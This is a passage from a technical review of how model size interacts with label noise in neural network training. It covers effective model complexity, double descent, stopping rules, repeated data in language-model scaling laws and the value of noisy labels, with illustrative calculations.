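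EMC probably explains only part of the disagreement between Wen and colleagues and Xue and colleagues. Xue and colleagues trained longer and on smaller datasets, which pushes a network of a given width further past the threshold, where the hypothesis predicts that more width should help. Stronger weight decay has the opposite effect, but a final ascent (a renewed rise in test loss at large widths) is hard to reconcile with the over-parameterized case of the hypothesis. Stephenson and Lee had noted a year earlier that linear models show such a rise and that nobody had yet observed it in deep networks.

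### Estimating EMC

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, estimated EMC by training networks on larger and larger subsets until they failed to fit them. Adapted to label noise and a fixed training length, the procedure is:

1. Fix everything in the training procedure, including the noise rate and the number of epochs, and choose ε.
2. Draw a small random subset, start from new random weights, train, and record the training error. Repeat with a few different seeds and take the average.
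3. If the average is at most ε, double the subset size and start again with new subsets and new weights.
4. Once the average exceeds ε, try sizes between the last success and the first failure.

For the narrow network in the example, with 200 epochs, 20% noise, ε = 0.02 and three seeds, the results might be:

| Subset size | Average training error | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
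| 10,000 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1.6% | Yes |
| 40,000 | 10.5% | No |
| 30,000 | 6.2% | No |
| 25,000 | 3.4% | No |

The EMC is therefore between 20,000 and 25,000. The subsets add up to 130,000 images, so the search processes 130,000 × 200 × 3 = 78 million images, nearly eight times as many as one ordinary run on the full training set. A network four times as wide needs about sixteen times as much arithmetic per image.

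With a constant learning rate, one long run can supply estimates for several training lengths, because the first 200 epochs of a 4,000-epoch run are the same as a 200-epoch run. This does not work if the learning rate follows a schedule that depends on the total length.

A large network may also fit the whole dataset, which shows only that its EMC is at least n. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, is too small to measure the wide network's EMC of 400,000. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues got around this limit by generating 20 million synthetic images. Their whole study of many architectures and optimizers took about 3,000 GPU hours.

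Unlike the original, their version of EMC leaves out training length. They trained each network until it reached a minimum of the loss, so that insufficient training would not confound their comparison of architectures. They checked for a minimum with three tests: the gradient had to be small, the loss had to stop falling for ten epochs, and the curvature of the loss had to rule out a saddle point (a flat spot from which the loss can still decrease in some direction). In the example, their method would give the narrow network an EMC of at least 50,000, which would be misleading for a 200-epoch comparison.

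### What a parameter count leaves out

EMC is proportional to the number of parameters in one simple model. When the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the d output weights, Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak at n = d. If EMC were proportional to the number of parameters in every model, there would be little reason to measure it.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the number of randomly labelled examples an ordinary network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its parameter count but stayed well below it. Adding layers raised EMC more per parameter than adding width did, and convolutional networks fitted more examples than fully connected networks or vision transformers with the same number of parameters. Two studies that each double the parameter count, one by adding layers and the other by adding width, may therefore move their networks towards the threshold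 by different amounts.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, raise a more basic objection to plotting test error against parameter count. They reran well-known double descent experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that the method of adding parameters changed partway along the horizontal axis.

A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each leaf. In the original tree experiment, the researchers first let a single tree grow more leaves. When it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging several full-sized trees. Test error began its second descent exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak in test error by switching earlier.

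They proposed counting effective parameters instead. In all these models, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example has one weight of 1, so its count is n. A model that averages the four nearest labels has a count of n × 4 × (1/4)² = n/4, and a single wrong label has a quarter of the influence on its prediction. Adding trees lowered the count on new inputs even when the model still fitted its training data. The double descent curves took the traditional U shape when plotted against effective parameters.

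This plausibly explains how a larger model can fit every wrong label and suffer less from each one. However, Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and it is an open question whether the explanation holds for them. The immediate lesson for comparing sizes is to enlarge the network in the same way throughout.

Generalized degrees of freedom is a related measure that does not require a weighted-sum formula. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) computes it by flipping some training labels, retraining, measuring how far the predictions for those examples move, and summing over all examples. The result resembles a sum of memorization scores, except that the experimenter changes the label instead of removing the example. With 200 examples, 20 flips at a time and 100 repetitions, the method takes 1,000 rounds of training,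 which is manageable for the paper's networks of a few dozen parameters but not for a ResNet.

### Other explanations for the peak over epochs

In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue that test error rises and falls during training because different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and each part has its own best time to stop. They dispute the explanation that effective model complexity passes the number of training samples.

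They first show this in linear regression with many more examples than parameters. Let feature i have variance v and true coefficient c, and let s be the variance of the label noise and η the step size. After t steps, the feature contributes approximately this much to the test error:

v c² (1 − ηv)^(2t) + (s/n) (1 − (1 − ηv)^t)².

The first term is the error from not having learned the coefficient yet, and it shrinks as training continues. The second is the error from fitting the noise, and it grows. The sum of the two is U-shaped and reaches its minimum sooner when ηv is larger. In one of their examples, two features have variances of 1 and 0.0225 and share the same step size, so the model learns the second about 44 times more slowly. The model is already fitting noise through the first feature while it still has most of the second left to learn. Total error therefore falls, rises and falls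 again, although the model never comes near the interpolation threshold.

Heckel and Yilmaz then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned faster than the others. When they lowered its learning rate, the peak disappeared and the best test error during training improved. In a ResNet-18, lowering the learning rate of the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

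This seems to be strong evidence that passing the threshold does not by itself produce a peak over epochs. It has little bearing on the peak over widths, which Heckel and Yilmaz treat as a separate phenomenon tied to over-parameterization. But it adds a possible confound. If widening a network changes how fast its layers learn relative to one another, that change may give two widths differently shaped test curves.

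Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18s at four widths with 0% to 10% label noise, using ten random seeds for each combination. The standard network (k = 64, where k is the number of channels in its first layer) and a wider one (k = 92) had a clear second peak over epochs only above about 2.5% label noise. The two narrower networks had little or no second peak at any noise level.

The benefit of early stopping also depended on width. At 7.5% noise, the wider network had its lowest test error at the end of training, but the standard one did not. At 10%, both had lower test error at the first dip than at the end. Using one simple stopping rule for both networks could favour either one, depending on the noise rate.

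Stephenson and Lee also removed the peak by changing the last layer's weights. At each point in training, they used a formula to approximate the values these weights would eventually reach, and substituted those values. Test error then did not peak as the networks went from fitting too few examples to fitting the whole training set, and under noise these networks did better than the standard ones. Stephenson and Lee call this, strictly speaking, a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis.

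Whether a missing peak refutes the hypothesis depends on how one reads it. As Nakkiran and colleagues wrote it, test error may rise or fall in the critical regime, so a missing peak does not refute it. But this also means the hypothesis makes no prediction in the regime where researchers most need one.

The last layer is central to both of these experiments. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) track a network's internal features separately from its last layer. They likewise attribute an example of double descent over epochs to worsening features and a poorly aligned last layer, and they blame non-standard training recipes for both problems. If they are right, at least some peaks are due more to the training recipe than to the size of the network.

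### Using EMC as a diagnostic

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that double descent matters much in practice. They observe that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and that suitable regularization, including early stopping, is expected to remove it. (Both also co-wrote the paper on parameter counting with Curth, so the two critiques are not independent.)

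Their point is reasonable for someone training a production model, but less reassuring for label-noise research, where experimenters often add a lot of noise on purpose, use little regularization and train until the network fits all the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the largest peaks under those conditions.

For such experiments, EMC is useful mainly for working out which regime each network is in, and this rarely requires a full estimate. The experimenter can record training error separately for correct and wrong labels during the runs already planned for the comparison. A network that has fitted few of the wrong labels by the end of training is still below the threshold, while one that fitted nearly all of them early is probably well above it. If a network finishes fitting them close to the end, the comparison is fragile and worth repeating with half and twice as many epochs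 to see whether the ranking of sizes changes.

Going further and forcing every size to have the same EMC would be a mistake. Training the wide network for fewer epochs or giving it more weight decay could each achieve this, but there is no reason to expect the same test error from both. The last-layer experiments show that procedures can fit the same training set and still differ in test error. Fitting speed also mediates the effect of size, so matching EMC would remove part of that effect. Fit-matched designs, which stop all sizes at the same training error, have this limitation too.

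## Training length: repeated epochs, a single pass and early stopping

Comparisons of model sizes often use the same number of epochs for every network. But if larger networks fit their training data faster, they are at a later stage of memorization than smaller ones at the same epoch.

### One epoch count, two stages of memorization

Suppose a small and a large network each train for 200 epochs on a ten-class dataset with 20% label noise. The numbers below are invented, and those in parentheses are for controls trained on clean labels.

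| Read at | Wrong labels fitted (small, large) | Test error, small | Test error, large | Size-by-noise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 1%, 5% | 30% (28%) | 20% (18%) | 0 points |
| Epoch 50 | 4%, 55% | 21% (18%) | 24% (12%) | 9 points |
| Epoch 200 | 40%, 100% | 24% (15%) | 25% (11%) | 5 points |
| Own best epoch | 6%, 8% | 20% (15%) | 17% (11%) | 1 point |

At epoch 10, the large network is 10 points ahead, and the noise has harmed both networks equally. By epoch 50, the large network has fitted more than half of the wrong labels and is 3 points behind, while the small network has barely started to memorize them. By epoch 200, the small network is memorizing them too, and the two are nearly level.

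In the last row, each run stops at its own best epoch. With noise, the best epoch is 80 for the small network and 18 for the large one, while both clean controls are still improving at epoch 200. The large network now leads by 3 points, and noise harms it only slightly more than it harms the small one.

Speed alone can produce much of this pattern. Let e(t) be the small network's test error after t epochs, and suppose the large network follows exactly the same curve, only s times as fast. At epoch t, the large network's error minus the small network's is

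e(st) − e(t).

If the curve falls until epoch t* and then rises, the large network is ahead at every epoch before t*/s and behind at every epoch after t*. With t* = 80 and s = 4, it leads until epoch 20 and trails from epoch 80 onwards, with the crossover somewhere in between. Both networks still reach the same lowest error. If training has to run for 100 epochs, a comparison at epoch 100 is a good reason to choose the small network, but it doesn't show that large networks cannot do as well on noisy labels.

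An experimenter who knows which labels are wrong can track the stage of memorization directly. *Planning to Learn* (2026) does this for MNIST with 30% of the labels flipped, by recording the average probability the network gives to the wrong label on mislabelled training examples. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this probability dips early and then rises for the rest of training. The low point is a more informative marker of the end of early learning than an epoch number, and plotting the probability for each model size would show how far apart the sizes are in their stage of memorization.

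### How model size affects fitting speed

The most direct measurements come from language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens. They counted a token as memorized if the model's top prediction for it was correct, and recorded how many times a model had to train on each example before it memorized a given share of the data.

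Among models that predict the next token, larger ones needed fewer epochs to memorize 90% of the training set. Size made almost no difference to how quickly they memorized 40%, because every model did so within the first few epochs.

The high threshold is more relevant to label noise. This measure is really training accuracy, so a model can score well on it by predicting ordinary text sensibly. But no model predicts 90% of the tokens in unseen text, so a model must fit particular passages to reach that level.

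Tirumala and colleagues had used different learning rates for different model sizes, so learning rate was a confound. They therefore trained some of the models across a range of learning rates. At any one rate, the larger models still reached 90% sooner.

The pattern was less simple for masked language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. On WikiText-103, smaller models were faster up to a threshold of roughly 60%, and larger ones were faster from about 70%. Tirumala and colleagues also tested a much bigger dataset of 39 billion tokens, counting weight updates instead of epochs, and there larger models were faster at every threshold. So it is a good default to assume that larger models fit faster, but this can be wrong early in training, which is when early-stopped models are compared.

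These models were fitting real text rather than wrong labels. Liu and Lu's finding that larger networks memorized wrong labels sooner is more directly relevant, although their networks were much smaller than these models.

### A single pass over fresh examples

In single-pass training, each label is a new draw from the noisy labelling process, so on average the updates reduce the noisy population loss. This is the loss over all the examples and noisy labels the process could produce.

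With symmetric noise at rate p and K classes, the expected loss on an image is

(1 − p) × loss(correct class) + p/(K − 1) × sum of the losses for the other classes.

Cross-entropy makes this as small as possible when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, giving 1 − p to the correct class and p/(K − 1) to each of the others. The correct class is still the most probable one if

1 − p > p/(K − 1), which is the same as p < (K − 1)/K.

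With ten classes and noise spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct class remains the most likely label as long as the noise is below 90%. At 40% noise, the ideal network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and each wrong class 0.044, so it makes no mistakes on clean test labels. Its test loss is still −ln 0.6 = 0.51 instead of 0, because its probabilities match the noisy training labels.

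The result also holds for ambiguous images. If a class has probability q under correct labelling, its probability under noisy labelling is

p/(K − 1) + q(1 − pK/(K − 1)).

Below the limit, the multiplier of q is positive, so the noise shrinks the gaps between the class probabilities but leaves their ranking unchanged. At 80% noise with ten classes, the gap between a class with probability 1 and each of the others falls from 1 to 0.11, and a network needs many more examples to detect it. Asymmetric noise can change the ranking. If most cats are labelled "dog", then "dog" is the most probable label for a cat, and more data will not correct this.

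A single pass keeps a network from training repeatedly on the same mislabeled image, but noise can still harm the network by slowing its learning. This effect could also depend on size, since a larger network may need fewer examples than a smaller one to learn a weak pattern, or may need more.

Training for repeated epochs uses each wrong label more often, and usually closer to the end of training, than a single pass does. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, training for 100 epochs takes 50,000 updates. Each wrong label contributes to 100 of them, the last on average 250 updates before the end. A single pass over 5 million images takes the same number of updates, but each wrong label contributes to only one, on average 25,000 updates before the end.

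A model can retain some of what it sees only once in training. Tirumala and colleagues inserted a batch of unseen text into training once, then continued on the usual data. The model's accuracy on that batch fell quickly, then levelled off at a value that was higher for larger models. They interpret this as larger models forgetting less.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because larger models would also have predicted more of the batch correctly without training on it. Inserting the batch several times raised the level for the 125-million-parameter model by only about a percentage point. A better test for label noise would insert images with random wrong labels, which a network is unlikely to predict unless it has trained on them.

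In single-pass training, accuracy measured on each batch before the weights are updated is a fair estimate of accuracy on unseen noisy data. If the label errors are purely random, this accuracy should not stay above 1 − p. If it does, the dataset probably contains duplicates that share the same wrong label, and the run is not really a single pass.

### Fresh and reused data compared

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared training for repeated epochs with training in a single pass. They generated 6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. One copy of each network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, and another trained on 5 million images in one pass. Everything else was the same, including the number of updates and the learning rate schedule.

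Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two copies' results on test images were often within 3 percentage points of each other. Networks that learned quickly from fresh data also generalized well from reused data. If this held under label noise, researchers could study the effect of model size in whichever setting was easier to run and apply the answer to the other.

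Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi found that a network trained for repeated epochs often has similar test soft error to one trained for the same number of steps on fresh data. Soft error is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The similarity probably does not hold under label noise. They chose soft error partly because ordinary error behaves differently in the two settings when labels are uncertain. With enough fresh data, a network's top answer approaches the most probable class, while a network that interpolates its training set behaves more like a random draw from the possible labels.

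At 20% symmetric noise, the ideal fresh-data network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on every image, so its soft error is 20% even though it makes no mistakes. A network that behaves like a random draw also has a soft error of 20%, but it is certain of the wrong class on 20% of images, so its ordinary error is 20% too.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi also stopped both copies once the reused-data copy reached 1% training error, and found larger gaps between the copies with small datasets or without data augmentation. They warn that the gap can also be large when test error rises and falls during training, as in epoch-wise double descent. Many label-noise experiments meet one or more of these conditions. They discuss purely random labels, from which neither copy can learn anything, but that case doesn't show what happens when 20% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

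Little direct evidence fills the gap. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, found no computer vision study of label noise with nearly unlimited labelled data, even though about 20% of the labels in JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, were wrong.

A finding from training for hundreds of epochs may not hold for a single pass. If large networks do badly after 500 epochs because they memorize sooner, that speed may be an advantage when they see each label only once. Likewise, a single-pass study that finds large networks robust has not tested whether they would memorize wrong labels on a tenth or hundredth pass.

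### Repeated data in language models

Studies of repeated text cover some of the range between one epoch and hundreds. The experiments discussed here did not add wrong labels, so they show how model size and repetition interact but not how much harm label noise would do.

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. Test loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times raised an 800-million-parameter model's test loss nearly to that of a model less than half its size.

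The damage peaked roughly where the loss on the repeated subset approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model can just about memorize the subset, but has to use much of its capacity to do so.

The harmful range also depended on size:

- At 122 repeats, there was almost no damage below 100 million parameters, and the dip was centred around 1 billion.
- At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a 1-billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size.

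An experimenter would conclude that larger models are more fragile after testing only 122 repeats, but less fragile after testing only 1,220. Hernandez and colleagues repeated ordinary text, so they measured the harm from memorizing without the extra harm of memorizing something false.

Repeating the whole dataset a few times is much safer. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% higher validation loss than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

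They summarize the value of repetition as an effective amount of data. With U unique tokens and R epochs,

effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15)).

By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh data, and 16 epochs about 10.5. The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, though, and they acknowledge that it underestimates the loss of runs that went wrong, such as some with 44 epochs.

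Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. For a model with N parameters, its simplest form is

penalty = P × (R − 1) × N/U,

where P is a constant that they fitted to their runs. At a fixed number of epochs and a fixed dataset, doubling the model doubles the penalty. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and even this one-constant version described the results much better than the effective-data formula.

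With limited data and a growing compute budget, Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues favoured larger models and fewer epochs. In one test of the larger-model recommendation, with 500 million unique tokens, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 epochs beat a 950-million-parameter model trained for 7 epochs with the same compute.

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the baseline. The earlier formula took its constants for single-epoch training from another group's experiments, and those constants explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%, and using them brought the two analyses into agreement. Part of the apparent effect of model size under repetition was therefore due to a poor estimate of performance without repetition.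 A label-noise study could make the same mistake by taking its clean-label results from another paper instead of running its own controls.

### What stays fixed as models grow

The direction of the size trend also depends on how the amount of data changes with size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with training on the same number of fresh tokens, closely followed one quantity:

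z = (R − 1) × N/U.

This is the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, where the extra loss grew almost in proportion to z (as z^1.07). With 1 billion unique tokens and five epochs, z is 0.4 for a model with 100 million parameters and 4 for one with 1 billion, so repetition adds about 12 times as much loss for the larger model. If the larger model gets ten times as many unique tokens, z is 0.4 for both and the difference disappears.

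They tested three ways of setting the amount of data:

| Held fixed across sizes | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | The best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Total tokens per parameter (20), with half of them from a subset repeated eight times | The extra loss was a third smaller on web text, and a fifth smaller on code, at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

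Most image experiments on label noise resemble the first row, since every network trains on the same dataset. If wrong labels behave like repeated text, large networks in these experiments will tend to peak and then get worse sooner than small ones. In that case, giving the large networks more images could remove much of the effect.

The order of repetition can affect the results even when models see each example the same number of times. Chai and Xiong compared going through the whole dataset several times with repeating each part several times before moving on. Repeating part by part raised the loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, more than most of the differences between sizes and epoch counts in their experiments. It also nearly removed the gap in loss between seen and unseen text, so a small gap does not show that a model has generalized well.

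Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate unique from total examples more explicitly. Writing T for the total number of examples processed and U for the number of unique ones, they model the loss as an increasing function of

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/U^δ.

The three terms stand for too little capacity, too little training and overfitting. The other letters are constants that depend on the architecture, dataset and training recipe. If U and T are fixed, setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best model size:

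N* = (αaU^δ / (γc))^(1/(α + γ)).

Beyond a certain size, a larger model does worse however long it trains, and more unique data raises this limit. For simple networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

Bryant and Liu's overfitting term does not depend on the number of epochs, unlike the penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' law. The laws differ at least partly because Bryant and Liu use the lowest validation loss at any checkpoint, which further training cannot make worse, whereas Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training. The choice of stopping point changes the form of the law, including how the harm depends on model size.

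Label noise would probably change the constants as well. For a linear model, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives an additional loss from label noise that grows roughly as the square root of training time, which shifts the best stopping point. The theory also implies that a fixed noise level may still matter as the dataset grows. Epoch limits from clean text may therefore not apply to noisy labels, so it is safer to measure the best stopping point at each noise rate.

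### Early stopping as part of the comparison

Early stopping means using an earlier checkpoint because performance on held-out data later gets worse. The main options suit different questions.

| Stopping rule | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same epoch for every size | Which size is better with this fixed recipe? | The ranking may hold only near that epoch |
| Each size's best epoch on a clean validation set | How well can each size do with careful stopping? | A real project may not have enough correct labels |
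| Each size's best epoch on a noisy validation set | How well would each size do in a project without clean labels? | Validation and training labels may share the same mistakes |
| Each size's best epoch on the test set | What is the upper limit for each size? | The result is too optimistic, perhaps more so for one size |

For a general claim about robustness, it is usually best to choose the stopping point using a clean validation set and to report the common-epoch results as well. The noisy runs and the clean controls each need their own stopping point, because noise can move the best epoch later, as *MANTRA* (2025) observed when fine-tuning language models on code data with 5% noise.

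Checkpoints have to be close enough together to capture each network's best point. If a large network goes through the same curve four times as fast as a small one, its peak is a quarter as wide in epochs. Saving a checkpoint every ten epochs might then capture the small network's peak but miss the large one's. Spacing checkpoints more closely early in training avoids most of this problem.

Choosing the best epoch on the test set overstates accuracy, and may overstate it more for one model size than for another. Suppose several checkpoints are equally good, but chance shifts each one's measured accuracy independently, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On average, the best of 10 will appear 0.6 points too accurate, and the best of 100 will appear 1 point too accurate. If a small network stays near its peak for 100 epochs and a large one for only 10, the small network gains an undeserved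 advantage of 0.4 points. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the true bias is probably smaller, but it may still differ between sizes.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three figures for each method: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch selected using a noisy validation set. It treats the first two as unrealistic because both need the test set. This seems too harsh on the average, which doesn't use the test set to choose anything and so lacks the optimistic bias of the best-epoch figure. Reporting all three would also help comparisons across model sizes, since a large gap between the best and average accuracies shows that the result depends on when training stops.

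A noisy validation set can work well if the experimenter selects checkpoints by accuracy. Symmetric label noise that is independent of the network's mistakes shrinks the accuracy differences between checkpoints but on average does not reorder them, so it only makes the choice less precise.

Selecting on validation loss is different. Suppose two checkpoints classify every image correctly in a ten-class problem. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.8, and each divides the rest equally among the other classes.

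| Checkpoint | Loss on clean labels | Loss with 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| Probability 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

Loss measured on noisy labels favours a less confident checkpoint than loss measured on clean labels does. Since networks tend to become more confident as they train, stopping on noisy loss will often select an earlier epoch than stopping on accuracy. If large networks become confident faster, this rule will end their training sooner, whether or not their accuracy has peaked.

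### Checkpoints from an unfinished schedule

Most training recipes lower the learning rate as training goes on. A checkpoint from epoch 50 of a 200-epoch run is therefore not equivalent to the end of a 50-epoch run, even though both networks have processed the same number of examples.

In a common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls smoothly to a tenth of its maximum over a run of length T:

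learning rate at epoch t = maximum × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt/T))].

At epoch 50 of 200, the learning rate is still 87% of its maximum, whereas a completed 50-epoch run would have ended at 10%. Large steps keep the weights moving around a good solution, and lowering the learning rate lets them settle, which usually improves test accuracy. With noisy labels, it may also let the network make the fine adjustments needed to fit individual wrong labels. The unfinished checkpoint can therefore score lower than the completed run because its weights have not settled, or higher because it has memorized fewer wrong labels.

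Early stopping turns this into a confound with size. In the first table of this section, the noisy runs did best at epoch 18 for the large network and epoch 80 for the small one. On a 200-epoch cosine schedule, the learning rate would be at 98% of its maximum for the large network and 69% for the small one. The large network would be further from the end of its schedule, so its 17% error might not be the best it could reach in 18 epochs.

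The simplest remedy is to train a separate run for each length, with the schedule ending when the run does. Muennighoff and colleagues matched the schedule to each run, as did Chai and Xiong, who warn that comparing intermediate checkpoints can rank training choices wrongly. An experimenter could train every size for 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 epochs, choose the best length for each size on a validation set, and then measure test error at that length.

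Bryant and Liu saved compute in three of their four experiments by getting finished results for several training lengths from one long run. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. At chosen points, they copied the network and lowered the copy's learning rate over a brief cooldown, while the main run continued at the constant rate. In their MNIST experiments, they kept the learning rate constant throughout, which makes every checkpoint a valid end point but leaves out the benefit of a cooldown.

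Under label noise, a network can memorize wrong labels during the cooldown. If the cooldown lasts ten epochs for every model size, a large network that fits four times as fast as a small one may memorize many more wrong labels in that time. Recording the fraction of wrong labels each network has fitted before and after the cooldown would show whether this has happened.

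## Dataset size and the amount and kind of noise

A paper that reports "20% label noise" has not said how many wrong labels the network trained on, or how many correct ones. Both follow from the noise rate and the number of unique examples:

wrong labels = noise rate × unique examples

correct labels = (1 − noise rate) × unique examples

| Unique examples | Noise rate | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
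|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| 14,000 | 71% | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples at 20% noise gives the network ten times as many wrong labels to memorize, but also ten times as many correct labels to learn from. Keeping the number of wrong labels at 1,000 in the larger dataset means cutting the noise rate to 2%. Keeping the number of correct labels at 4,000 while raising the number of wrong ones to 10,000 pushes the rate up to 71%. An experimenter therefore can't change just one of dataset size, noise rate, number of wrong labels and number of correct labels.

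Dataset size matters when comparing model sizes because the two often change together. Language-model developers usually train larger models on more text, so at a fixed noise rate the larger model also sees more correct examples. In most image experiments, models of every size train on the same dataset, so larger models have more parameters per example.

### What a noisy label is worth

For two classes and symmetric noise, learning theory offers an exchange rate between noisy and clean labels. If each label is wrong with probability η, then n noisy labels carry about as much information as

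n(1 − 2η)²

clean ones. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trace the factor to older bounds on the number of examples needed to learn from randomly flipped labels.

The reason is a matter of variance. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and suppose the correct labels in some group of similar examples average m. Flipping a fraction η of them changes the average to

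(1 − η)m − ηm = (1 − 2η)m.

To recover m, one divides the observed average by 1 − 2η. This also magnifies the random error in the average, and its variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². When m is close to zero, a single label has a variance of about 1 with or without noise, so the estimate from n noisy labels has variance

1 / (n(1 − 2η)²),

which is what n(1 − 2η)² clean labels would give.

At η = 0.2, the factor is 0.6² = 0.36, so 50,000 noisy labels are about as useful as 18,000 clean ones. This is well below the 40,000 labels that are correct, because nobody knows which 40,000 they are. The 10,000 wrong labels cancel 10,000 correct ones and also add randomness. At η = 0.4, the same dataset is only as useful as 2,000 clean labels.

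The formula is approximate. If 90% of the group belongs to one class, m is 0.8, and the same calculation without the approximation gives about 8,400 clean labels instead of 18,000. Noise loses more information in this case because clean labels that nearly always agree are very informative. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest approximating the factor by the square of the fraction of correct labels, but at η = 0.2 this gives 0.64, so the exact expression is safer.

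More importantly, the formula comes from bounds, not from measurements of deep networks. The bounds concern a loss that corrects for a known noise rate, whereas most experiments train on the noisy labels without correction. The formula also does not depend on model size.

Subramanyam and colleagues did run experiments, though with corrupted text and not flipped labels. They trained one model for translation and one for predicting text, on three amounts of data each, and corrupted half the tokens in up to 50% of the examples. They then fitted

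loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and Q the fraction of examples left intact. The fitted γ was 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for text prediction. Since theory suggested exponents of 1 or more, they concluded that the models were much more robust than expected.

That comparison seems to mix two definitions. If the effective amount of data is D × Q^g, the loss contains (D × Q^g)^β, so γ should equal βg. Dividing the fitted γ by the fitted β gives g of about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for text prediction. Corrupting half of the text-prediction examples was therefore about as harmful as removing them, which is close to what the theory predicts for this kind of noise.

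The law also adds separate terms for model size and data quality, with no interaction between them, so by construction noise raises the loss by the same amount at every model size. The experiments used one model size per task, so they could not have tested this.

### Diluting correct labels with random ones

Most experimenters corrupt a fixed dataset, so adding noise also removes correct labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the two. They kept every correctly labelled example and added α further examples for each one, with labels drawn at random from all K classes. Some of the random labels are right by chance, so the noise rate is

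α/(1 + α) × (1 − 1/K).

| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Noise rate | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (top five guesses) |

On MNIST, the noise was within one percentage point of 90%, the level at which labels become useless. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved that, below that threshold, certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the amount of data grows without limit. The proof doesn't establish whether large or small networks need fewer examples to get close to that classifier.

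The amount of data needed does rise with the noise. For 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels at ten random labels each, and 10,000 at fifty. The variance argument predicts this fairly well. The correct class leads every other class by 1/(1 + α) of the labels, so c correct labels, diluted to c(1 + α), are worth roughly

c(1 + α) × 1/(1 + α)² = c/(1 + α)

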